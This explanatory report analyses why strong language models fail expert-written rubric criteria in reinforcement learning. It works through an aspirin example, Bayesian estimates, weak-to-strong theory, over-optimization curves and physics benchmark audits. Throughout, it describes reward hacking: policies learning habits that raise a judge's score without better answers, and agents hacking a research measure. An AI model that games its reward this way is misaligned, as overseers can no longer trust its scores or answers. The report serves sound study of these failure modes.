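# When a Strong AI Model Fails an Expert's Grading Criterion: Superior Knowledge or Reward Hacking?

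## What can it mean when a model fails an expert's criterion?

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the program can compare the result with a known solution or run software tests. Most medical, legal and scientific advice cannot be checked this way, so developers increasingly rely on rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer contains, and often ask specialists to write them.

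When a strong model fails an expert's criterion, the expert may be right and the model wrong, as most people would assume of a weak model. But the expert may have made a mistake that the model did not. Or the model may have learned habits that earn points without improving its answers, which researchers call reward hacking. An overseer who confuses these cases could reward the model's errors by rewriting a sound criterion to suit it, or train it out of a correct answer by keeping a false criterion.

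In this report, the policy is the model being trained or tested. A criterion is one checkable statement by which an answer earns or loses points; a reference answer or a software test also counts as a criterion. A rubric is the weighted list of criteria for one task. The judge is the program or language model that decides whether an answer meets a criterion.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in May 2025, showed how far expert rubrics could scale. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). Each criterion is worth positive or negative points. One language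 model, GPT-4.1, grades the answers, and *ClinConsensus* (2026) notes that OpenAI checked its grading against physicians only afterwards.

OpenAI built HealthBench to measure models. Two months later Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the same kind of checklist to train one. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, their basic reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

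$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. With a single criterion of weight 1, the formula reduces to the right-or-wrong reward commonly used for math problems.

In an invented case, a 62-year-old man with no history of heart disease or stroke and no unusual risk of bleeding asks how to avoid a first heart attack. His estimated chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years is 12%. A physician has written three criteria for the answer. The policy advises him not to start aspirin but covers everything else in the criteria.

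| Criterion | Weight | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends starting daily low-dose aspirin | 5 | not met |
| Recommends checking blood pressure and cholesterol | 3 | met |
| Recommends exercise and not smoking | 2 | met |

The answer scores (0 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5. The same answer with a recommendation to start aspirin would score 1.0.

Gunjal and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to one prompt and compares each with the rest of the group. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers. Three recommend aspirin and score 1.0, and the fourth advises against it and scores 0.5. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.217, so the fourth answer gets a value of about −1.73 and the others get about +0.58. The update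 then makes the model less likely to advise against aspirin. A false criterion in a test only lowers the model's score, but in training it teaches the model the false claim.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) handles negative weights by giving an answer the absolute value of the weight if it avoids the fault, then dividing the total earned by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. If the physician changed the aspirin weight from 5 to −5, the score of the answer against aspirin would rise to 1.0 and the score of the answer for it would fall to 0.5, so the sign of this one weight determines which advice the training reinforces.

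The method spread quickly. By August 2026, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) called it a standard way to train models on tasks without verifiable answers in *Rubric Dropout*. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) applies the weighted share almost unchanged to agents that write research reports, and *Autorubric* (2026) trains a small model on prompts with about seven expert-curated yes-or-no criteria each. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe some newer systems that also revise the rubric as the policy changes.

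The biggest change has been in who writes the criteria. Chen and colleagues report that language models now generate most rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues had already taken this approach in most of their experiments, using a model to derive 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer. In one comparison, a policy trained on such rubrics scored 35.9% on held-out HealthBench prompts, against 34.8% for a policy trained on physicians' criteria. Physicians' criteria are still used for evaluation. *Rubricon* (2026) trains on machine-written rubrics and then scores the result against HealthBench, and *InclusionMed* (2026) uses a successor, HealthBench Professional, with 525 cases drawn from clinicians' queries. So when a policy fails an expert's criterion, that criterion may have been written by a physician or by another model paraphrasing one.

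Instead of using a weighted sum, the best variant in *Rubrics as Rewards* showed the judge the whole rubric and had it return one grade from 1 to 10. Developers then don't have to tune weights, but it is harder to trace a low reward to the criterion that caused it.

### The aspirin criterion and the evidence

The example uses an invented patient and rubric to pose a real medical question. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022) recommends against starting low-dose aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke at 60 or older. The recommendation applies to people who, like the man in the example, have no known cardiovascular disease and no increased risk of bleeding.

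The Task Force, an independent panel that grades the evidence for preventive care, reviewed 13 randomised trials with 161,680 participants. Low-dose aspirin lowered the odds of a non-fatal heart attack by 12% but had no significant effect on deaths. It raised the odds of major gastrointestinal bleeding by 58% and of bleeding inside the skull by 31%. Older people already bleed more often, so the same relative increase harms more of them. In the panel's simulations, people who started aspirin in their sixties generally lost life-years, and they gained or lost a little quality-adjusted life depending on their cardiovascular risk.

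On this evidence, the policy gave the right advice and the physician's criterion is wrong, but the mistake is understandable. The panel reached its conclusion with moderate certainty, and the simulated benefit for people in their sixties is around zero. A specialist who trained under older guidance could easily write that criterion.

### Five explanations

An overseer who sees only the score knows none of this. The overseer faces a disputed item, meaning a task on which the policy's answer conflicts with the criterion and nobody yet knows why. Five explanations are possible.

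A criterion error is a criterion that is false, outdated or at odds with the task, such as the aspirin criterion. Such errors can enter easily when criteria don't require citations. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for having no formal link between its criteria and the hierarchy of medical evidence. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a stricter process, in which clinicians tied every medical claim in a criterion to at least one traceable source and two independent reviewers adjudicated disputes. A cited guideline can still go out of date, but the citation lets later readers find the source and check it.

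A narrow criterion accepts one valid answer and rejects other valid ones. The aspirin criterion, which gives points only for starting aspirin, used to be narrow. In 2016 the Task Force left the decision to the individual for people aged 60 to 69 with a ten-year risk of at least 10%, so a doctor could reasonably have advised the man either way. The criterion would have rejected reasonable advice not to start aspirin. The evidence has since changed, and the same criterion is now false.

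Criterion errors and narrow criteria are hard to tell apart from the text of a rubric. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, planted known defects in expert-written rubrics and trained a classifier to identify each defect from statistical measures of the rubric. One of the pairs the classifier confused most often was "misaligned" criteria, which are close to criterion errors, and "rigid" criteria, which correspond to narrow ones. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, use a version of the same taxonomy that puts both under one label. They add that a physician's authorship may be evidence that a criterion is medically sound, but not that it is a good measure.

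A judging error occurs when a judge wrongly applies a sound criterion. Suppose the physician has corrected the rubric, so that the points now go to answers that advise against starting aspirin. The policy writes that at the man's age the bleeding risk outweighs the benefit and that he can leave aspirin alone. The judge finds no explicit warning and marks the criterion as not met. Mahmoud and colleagues estimated how often such errors occur by comparing several judges with the majority vote of three frontier models. On medical answers, GPT-5 wrongly withheld credit in 3.0% of its decisions and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini in 6.8%. Because the panel also consists of models, these are rates of disagreement with stronger judges rather than with the truth. Developers accept weaker judges because training needs a verdict on every answer at every step, and the stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* cost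 twenty times as much per token.

An honest error is a wrong answer that the policy gives while trying to be right. "Trying" need not imply an inner life; it means that the answer depends on the facts of the case, as the model represents them, and not on how to collect points. Suppose the man in the example has taken aspirin since he was 52, without any bleeding, and asks whether to continue. The Task Force treats continuing differently from starting, since the benefit keeps accruing as long as he has no bleeding, and around 75 is a reasonable age to consider stopping. A criterion might give points to answers that do not tell him to stop merely because he is over 60. A policy that applies the rule for new users to him rightly fails this criterion.

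Reward hacking, or gaming, is behaviour that raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Published definitions differ in scope. Yang and colleagues define it as catering to the training judge's preferences, and detect it when that judge's score keeps rising while a stronger judge's score falls. Mahmoud and colleagues also count cases in which the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric omits something important. The wider definition suits disputed items better because an overseer cannot assume that the rubric is complete. Neither definition requires the policy to intend anything.

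Gaming can explain a failed criterion, even though the failure loses points, if the policy gains points elsewhere. Suppose many rubrics in its training heavily rewarded warnings and referrals. The policy might then have learned to discourage every drug and send every patient to a doctor, and it would lose the five points for aspirin as a side effect of a habit that usually raises its score. Gaming can also lead to a failure when the judge changes. A policy might write that many people in the man's position consider low-dose aspirin. A lenient training judge could count this vague sentence as a recommendation, and a stricter one at test time could reject it. Still, a policy that loses points on the disputed criterion and gains none elsewhere shows little sign of gaming.

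Which explanation holds determines the repair.

| Explanation | Criterion | Policy's answer | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion error | false, outdated or off-task | right or wrong | the criterion |
| Narrow criterion | valid but too restrictive | valid, in a form the criterion excludes | the range of answers it accepts |
| Judging error | sound | meets the criterion | the judge or its instructions |
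| Honest error | sound | wrong | the policy, through further training |
| Gaming | sound or flawed | right or wrong | the reward, and any other scores the habit inflated |

### Why a wrong criterion does not clear the model

An answer can be bad even when the criterion it fails is wrong and the task has only two possible verdicts. If starting aspirin is the wrong advice for the man, then advising against it is right. But the policy might justify that advice by claiming that aspirin does nothing to prevent heart attacks, which the trials contradict. Or it might suggest daily ibuprofen instead, which belongs to a class of drugs that also raises the risk of bleeding.

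Most expert questions have more than two possible answers. A rubric printed in *Rubrics as Rewards* concerns a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit of 40 by his weight and by 0.3 to get 780 milliequivalents of bicarbonate. It then recommends about 150 over the first four hours as a cautious partial correction, but gives no calculation linking the two figures. An essential criterion with weight 5 requires about 150. An answer that recommends 300 and satisfies every other criterion scores 18 out of 23 under the signed formula, or 0.78. A specialist might reject 150 on review, but that would not show that 300 is safe.

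A rubric also doesn't cover everything in an answer. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single clinical errors into otherwise unchanged answers and found that both versions often received the same score under physicians' rubrics. In one example, a hundredfold overdose did not change the score. An overseer who removes a false criterion and restores the points therefore still needs to check the answer.

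A policy can also give correct advice and still be gaming the scoring. The policy that discourages every drug happens to give the 62-year-old good advice. It would also discourage aspirin for a man who had already had a heart attack, although the Task Force's recommendation does not apply to him and doctors widely use aspirin for such patients. A search of the literature can settle whether the advice is correct, but not whether the policy was gaming, because that depends on what produced the answer. To find out, someone has to change the patient or the scoring and see whether the advice changes.

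For the same reason, more than one of the five explanations can be true at once. A single task can involve an outdated criterion, a careless judge and a policy that optimizes for points. Proving that the criterion was false removes one reason to distrust the policy, but not the others.

### Why the question grows harder as models improve

On HealthBench, physicians could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them. By April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians without any help, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because doctors do not normally write chat-style replies. It also measures how well an answer meets physicians' criteria, which is not quite the same as medical knowledge. Even so, the people who write the criteria can no longer assume that they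 would have written a better answer than the model.

As a policy makes fewer mistakes, false criteria account for a larger share of its failures. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 criteria are false, and that a policy fails all 50 by answering correctly. If it also fails 450 sound criteria through its own mistakes, false criteria account for one failure in ten. If it fails only 50 sound criteria, false criteria account for half. A failed criterion is then much weaker evidence against the policy, even though the rubric is no worse.

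Rubrics are also less able to distinguish between the answers strong policies give. Chen and colleagues observe that a mark of met or not met separates a poor answer from an acceptable one, but is bad at separating good from excellent. Competence alone does not remove gaming either. With a weak judge, Mahmoud and colleagues saw undeserved credit grow by a similar amount in policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

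A specialist can quickly correct a novice's mistake, but when a model knows about as much as the specialist, a correct objection to the criterion and a fluent defence of an error may look alike. The specialist who has to choose between them may also share the mistaken belief that went into the criterion.

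## How likely is it that the criterion is wrong?

An overseer can roughly estimate the chance that a failed criterion is wrong before anyone looks at the disputed item. The estimate uses three rates: $e$, the share of criteria that are wrong (including narrow criteria, since they also reject valid answers); $d$, the chance that the policy fails a wrong criterion; and $m$, the chance that it fails a sound one.

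### From failure rates to a probability

Wrong criteria that the policy fails make up a share $e\,d$ of all criteria, and sound criteria that it fails make up $(1-e)\,m$. Every failure belongs to one of these two groups, so the probability that a failed criterion is wrong is

$$P=\frac{e\,d}{e\,d+(1-e)\,m}$$

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability that a criterion is wrong when the policy fails it. Suppose 5% of criteria are wrong and the policy fails 90% of those because it knows better. Out of 1,000 criteria, 50 are wrong and the policy fails 45 of them. A weak policy might also fail half of the 950 sound criteria, which adds 475 failures. Only 45 of its 520 failures, or about 9%, then come from wrong criteria, so an overseer who always sided with the specialist would rarely be wrong.

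A strong policy that fails only 2% of the sound criteria adds 19 failures instead of 475, so 45 of its 64 failures, about 70%, come from wrong criteria. With these values of $e$ and $d$, most failures come from wrong criteria when $m$ is below about 4.7%.

But $m$ combines honest error with gaming. If the policy fails 2% of sound criteria through honest error and another 10% through gaming, it fails 114 of them in total, and $P$ falls to about 28%. This policy may know as much medicine as the previous one, but gaming causes 95 of its 159 failures.

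Training can also lower $d$, because the policy may learn the wrong answers that the rubric rewards. If $d$ drops to 30% while $m$ stays at 2%, the policy fails 15 wrong criteria and 19 sound ones, and $P$ is about 44%. Its total failures fall from 64 to 34 only because it now satisfies 30 more wrong criteria, which no longer produce disputes. The lower total is therefore not evidence that the policy has improved.

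| Policy | $d$ | $m$ | Wrong criteria failed (of 50) | Sound criteria failed (of 950) | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 50% | 45 | 475 | 9% |
| Strong | 90% | 2% | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| Strong, with gaming | 90% | 12% | 45 | 114 | 28% |
| Strong, has learned many of the wrong answers | 30% | 2% | 15 | 19 | 44% |

How far $d$ falls seems to depend on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct training answers with wrong ones that the model itself often gave. Alibaba's Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced. Meta's Llama models did worse once half were wrong, and in mathematics they fitted the wrong answers nearly as fast as the right ones.

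### What a failure rate leaves open

The overseer usually sees only the total failure rate, $e\,d+(1-e)\,m$, which is one equation with three unknowns. The strong policy in the table fails 64 criteria, 45 of which are wrong. Another policy could also fail 64, of which 15 are wrong and 49 sound, making $P$ 23%. Both policies get the same score on the same rubric, but the overseer should treat their objections quite differently.

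The formula also assumes that the three average rates apply to the item in question, but the criteria in a rubric vary a lot. A criterion about starting aspirin, where the official advice changed in 2022, is more likely to be out of date than one about checking blood pressure. If 20% of the criteria in such an area were wrong, the strong policy's $P$ would be 92% instead of 70%. But the questions that specialists get wrong may also be hard for the policy, in which case $m$ would rise along with $e$.

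The formula should also include judging errors, because wrongly withheld credit adds to $m$. At the 3.0% rate that Mahmoud and colleagues found for GPT-5, the strong policy's $P$ falls from 70% to about 49%. Small rates of judging error matter more for stronger policies because those policies make fewer honest errors, so judging errors account for a larger share of $m$.

Even a high $P$ does not clear the policy, whose own answer may be wrong too.

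### Students that outperform their teachers

Replacing the invented values of $d$ and $m$ with realistic ones requires knowing how a model responds to flawed supervision. Researchers study this by using a small language model in place of the human expert. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large models from the GPT-4 family on labels produced by smaller ones. The large models outperformed the smaller ones in almost every setting, even though training rewarded them only for matching the smaller models' labels. This effect is called weak-to-strong generalization.

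Burns and colleagues measured how much of the gap a student model closes between its teacher's accuracy and the accuracy it would reach with correct labels. With the smallest teachers and the largest students, the median across 22 language tasks was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when the training also reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions. In reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which answer people prefer, students usually closed only about 10% of the gap. Of the tasks studied, reward modelling is the closest to scoring answers against a rubric.

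The students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some of the teachers' mistakes. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. The counterpart of $d$ in these experiments is the rate at which a student departs from a wrong label, and it rose with the size of the student.

In Anthropic's more recent *automated alignment researchers* study, two human researchers spent a week applying the method to a chat task with a small Qwen teacher and a larger Qwen student, and recovered 23% of the gap. Agents running on Claude, Anthropic's own model, then recovered 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could improve the figure because the task had known correct answers to measure against. Even so, Anthropic reports that the agents hacked the measure in ways its researchers had not anticipated.

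### A theorem in favour of disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it disagrees with it. The theorem concerns predictions of a number, such as a patient's risk. Let $f$ be the truth, $g$ the teacher's predictions and $s$ the student's. Write $\|a-b\|^2$ for the average squared difference between two sets of predictions over all cases. The student chooses, from the set $V$ of all the functions it can express, the one closest to the teacher's labels. If $V$ is convex, which means that any weighted average of two functions in $V$ is also in $V$, and if the truth $f$ lies in $V$, then

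$$\|s-f\|^2\;\le\;\|g-f\|^2-\|s-g\|^2$$

The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus their disagreement.

The proof is a piece of geometry. Picture $V$ as a region, with the teacher $g$ possibly outside it. The student $s$ is the point of $V$ nearest to $g$, and the truth $f$ is some other point of $V$. Because $V$ is convex, the whole line from $s$ to $f$ lies inside it. Take a small step of size $\lambda$ along that line. The new point cannot be closer to $g$ than $s$ is, so

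$$\|s+\lambda(f-s)-g\|^2\;\ge\;\|s-g\|^2$$

Expanding the left side and cancelling $\|s-g\|^2$ leaves

$$\lambda^2\|f-s\|^2+2\lambda\,\langle f-s,\;s-g\rangle\;\ge\;0$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average product of the two differences. Dividing by $\lambda$ and letting it shrink to zero shows that $\langle f-s,\,s-g\rangle\ge 0$. In the picture, the angle at $s$ between the directions to $g$ and to $f$ is at least a right angle. The side opposite that angle runs from teacher to truth, and its square is

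$$\|g-f\|^2=\|s-f\|^2+\|s-g\|^2+2\,\langle f-s,\;s-g\rangle$$

The last term is not negative, so the teacher's error is at least the sum of the other two squares. Rearranging this gives the theorem, which is Pythagoras' theorem except that the equality becomes an inequality when the angle is wider than 90 degrees.

Suppose two equally large groups of patients both have a true ten-year risk of 12%. They differ only in the clinic they attend, which the student cannot take into account, so it must give both groups the same estimate. The teacher estimates 15% for one group and 11% for the other. The student fits these estimates best with their average, 13%. The teacher's squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. The student differs from the teacher by 2 points in each group, so their squared disagreement is 4. The student's own squared error is 1, which equals the teacher's average of 5 minus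 the disagreement of 4.

The student has removed the teacher's spurious difference between clinics but kept the one-point upward bias. If the teacher had said 15% for both groups, the student would have copied the estimate perfectly, with no disagreement and no gain. So the theorem covers only errors that the student cannot express. The student can still learn simple, consistent errors, such as a specialist's habit of recommending aspirin to every patient over 60.

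Charikar and colleagues also tested the relation on synthetic data, molecular properties and text. The gain usually followed the disagreement closely, even with some non-convex classes of functions. The theorem was less reliable as a numerical guarantee. On one molecular dataset, it implied that the best student's error would be at most about 0.90, but the error was 1.07. On two others, the calculated limit was sometimes negative, which is impossible for a squared error. A second theorem in the same paper adds error terms for a finite sample and for a truth that the student can only approximate. These terms were evidently not small in these tests.

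When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles and gave the teacher the better representation of the data, the relation reversed, and the student's loss in accuracy roughly matched its disagreement with the teacher. In the clinic example, suppose the true risks are 15% and 9% and the teacher knows both. The student still has to give one estimate for both, and says 12%. Its squared error is 9 and the teacher's is 0, so all of the student's disagreement with the teacher is error.

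Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that comparing the two sets of predictions cannot show which situation holds. They construct two worlds that differ only in the unseen truth. The student receives the same inputs and teachers' labels in both worlds and makes the same predictions, so its disagreement with the first teacher is 1 in both. Yet its squared error is 1 higher than that teacher's in one world and 3 lower in the other. An overseer therefore cannot use the theorem to treat disagreement as evidence of superior knowledge without first having reason to believe that the truth lies within what the student can express.

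### Why a rubric falls outside the theorem

Reinforcement learning on a rubric breaks several of the theorem's conditions, of which convexity is probably the least important. The functions that a large neural network can express do not form a convex set, but *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) gets a similar result for mixtures of $k$ strong models, with an error term that vanishes as $k$ grows. It also extends the theorem from squared loss to a family of losses that includes the usual one for classification, so the theorem is not limited to predicting numbers.

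A more serious difficulty is that a large language model can express the specialist's mistake, for example by writing "start low-dose aspirin". If $g$ lies inside $V$, the point of $V$ nearest to the teacher is the teacher itself, so the student copies it exactly, the disagreement is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any gain. Whatever keeps a strong model from copying such errors must therefore be something other than an inability to express them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the explanations in earlier theory: the student has more capacity than its teacher, its training penalizes complexity more heavily, or the training stops early. It also gives a case in linear regression in which the student needs none of these advantages. An overseer cannot use these results to determine whether a given policy escaped a given error.

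The objective is also different. Training moves the theorem's student as close as possible to the teacher's labels and no further. Reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward the highest possible reward, so under the aspirin rubric the pressure to recommend aspirin continues however far the policy moves from the specialist's view.

The theorem also assumes that the teacher labels a fixed collection of inputs, and both errors are averages over that collection. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the answers that the judge scores, and training shifts these answers toward ones the judge overrates. A judge that errs on one answer in a thousand at the start can err far more often later, as the answers it misjudges become more common.

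### When optimization goes too far

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this drift affects quality. Human judgments were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as true quality. They used this model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and then optimized policies against the proxies.

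They recorded how far each policy had moved from its starting version, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of its answers had changed. With $\delta$ for the square root of that divergence, true quality under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(\delta)=\delta\,(\alpha-\beta\log\delta)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Quality first rises, reaches its peak at $\delta=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ (here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms) and then falls. With invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the gain is 1 at a distance of 1 and peaks at about 1.36 at a distance of 2.7. At 7.4 it is back to zero, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training. The proxy's score keeps rising meanwhile. This is reward over-optimization.

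Optimizing against a proxy can raise its score more than true quality for two reasons. The first is that if the score is true quality plus random noise, choosing answers with high scores partly selects for favorable noise. When the noise and the quality are normally distributed and vary equally, true quality rises on average by only half as much as the score. This slows the improvement but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to the second reason, which is that the policy produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may have learned from its training data that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

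The same thing happened with a larger policy. True reward peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting policy for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same, though the larger model started out better and had less to gain. Penalizing distance from the starting policy had about the same effect as stopping training early.

The curve holds only under certain conditions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, since it still ranks them correctly. A criterion that every answer meets has the same effect. A proxy does damage only if its errors favour the answers that optimization pushes toward. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds more specifically that performance depends mainly on the proxy's accuracy among the best answers, where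 a strong policy's answers are concentrated.

The possible gain from optimizing against a proxy also depends on how much data the proxy was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that this gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M,K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, allowing more divergence brings no benefit and risks over-optimization. More data helps, but slowly. By this rule, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons support would take about a trillion comparisons. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so the rule is still untested in reinforcement learning.

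### The same curve with rubrics

Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can over-optimize a rubric, as it can a learned reward model, even though the rubric states its requirements openly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge scored its answers to 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts. According to the stronger judge, the answers met 31.2% of the rubric by weight near step 240 and less after that, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a parallel run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports the same divergence for a policy trained directly on HealthBench, using a panel of three stronger judges that counted a criterion as met only when all three agreed.

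The formula limits how much of the 22-point decline could come from the policy learning better science than the rubric writers knew. The rubrics stayed the same, so $e$ was constant. If 5% of the criteria by weight were wrong, a policy that went from meeting all the wrong criteria to failing all of them would lose only 5 points, so at least 17 of the 22 points would have to come from sound criteria. The medical decline is much smaller. The average over steps 400 to 600 was 28.2%, 3 points below the peak, and wrong criteria could in principle account for the whole decline. The stronger judge is also a model, and its errors may change as the answers change. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found that the late answers were increasingly uniform and template-like, which fits gaming better than new knowledge.

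Hiding a random part of each rubric at every training step, a remedy designed for this problem, reduced the fall on science questions only from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18.

### Two kinds of distance

The theorem and the curve measure different distances, which is why they seem to support opposite conclusions about a policy that has moved far from its supervisor. Charikar and colleagues measure how far the student remains from the teacher's labels after fitting them as well as it can. Gao and colleagues measure how far the policy has moved from its own starting point. In their experiments, it moves by satisfying the proxy better and better, so the harm comes with growing agreement with the proxy.

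Burns and colleagues saw both effects within single training runs. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then dropped before it had gone through the data once, because it began to fit the teacher's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap in reward modelling and 15 in the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory and warns against training the strong model for too long on weak supervision.

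For a disputed item, it therefore matters when the disagreement arose. If the policy advised against aspirin before any training on the rubric, and still does despite losing points, the pressure to score cannot easily explain the advice, although the starting model may have been wrong. If the advice first appeared late in training, as scores on other criteria rose, gaming is much more plausible.

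Any analysis of scores and disagreements still requires some verified answers. Li and Cai show that, for linear models, the number needed to choose between supervisors depends on the directions in which the supervisors' labels leave the truth unresolved, not on the size of the student. An overseer who wants only $P$ can estimate it directly, without separate values for $e$, $d$ and $m$, by checking a random sample of failed criteria against the facts. If 35 of 50 sampled criteria are wrong, $P$ is about 70%, with a 95% margin of roughly 13 percentage points. That margin covers only sampling error, so it would not reflect the mistake if reviewers shared the specialist's outdated belief and judged the aspirin criterion correct. Checking more criteria would not fix this.

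## What have experts found when they re-checked the failures?

Researchers have re-checked failures in physics, programming, medicine and image recognition. Most of those failures came from a faulty question, answer key or scoring program. But these benchmarks mostly compare an answer with one reference answer or run it through software tests, and few of the teams also checked the answers that had passed. Both facts limit how far the results apply to an expert's rubric.

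### Six physics benchmarks

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, re-checked six benchmarks (standard tests) with a team of physicists, most of them at Yale. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw on existing exercises and exams. Specialists wrote new questions for HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark and CritPt.

The physicists reviewed questions from CMT-Benchmark and CritPt whether or not a model had failed them. For the other four benchmarks, they reviewed only failures by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The model got up to five attempts per question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one on PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. The benchmarks' scoring rejected every attempt on 250 of 502 questions.

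Physics PhD students sorted these 250 failures by cause. They recorded a benchmark error if the question or reference answer was flawed, a grader error if the grader had rejected a correct answer, and a model error if the model was wrong.

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
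| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

On the three benchmarks that draw on existing questions, 148 of 152 failures came from the benchmark or its scoring. Across all four benchmarks, 238 of 250 failures (95%) did.

Some of the grading mistakes were elementary. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight $P$, with a fourth ball resting on top. GPT-5.6-Sol answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$. The reference answer, $\sqrt{6}\,P/18$, is the same quantity, but the scoring program compares how expressions are written, so it gave the model zero. An HLE-Physics question about the angles between stars asks for a ratio of two quantities of the form $1-\cos\theta$. Neither quantity can be negative, so the ratio can't be either, but the reference answer is $-\sqrt{2}$. A reviewer traced this to a mistake in the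 final arithmetic. The result should have been $2-\sqrt{2}$, which was the model's answer.

The students also saw an AI-generated preliminary review of each case, which may have influenced them. Two students labelled 196 of the questions and agreed on 140 (71%), and a third settled the rest. But in 34 of the 56 disagreements, both students blamed the test and differed only on whether its materials or its scoring was at fault. In the other 22, one student blamed the model. Even if the model had been at fault in all 22, at least 86% of the 250 failures would still have been caused by the test.

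The label "benchmark error" does not show that the model was right, because the students applied it to every defective question, whatever the model had answered. Only the 95 cases labeled as grader errors are confirmed correct answers, although Ansari and colleagues say the model often gave a correct solution when the reference answer was wrong.

Removing defective questions can raise a model's score even if it doesn't answer more questions correctly. GPT-5.6-Sol's average score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit removed 86 of the 202 questions, all of which the model had failed in the audit run. Its number of correct answers went from about 96 to about 91, so the whole rise comes from the removal. If experts could repair those 86 questions, its score on all 202 might be anywhere between 45% and 88%.

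CMT-Benchmark provides better evidence because its reviewers repaired defective questions instead of dropping them. A specialist in condensed matter theory checked each of the 50 questions, and had to outline an approach before reading the reference solution. The specialists found defects in 30 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. Under the same scoring method, the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, or from about 31 correct answers to 43. Some of that gain may have come from the repairs making questions clearer and therefore easier, although the specialists tried only to correct errors and supply missing assumptions.

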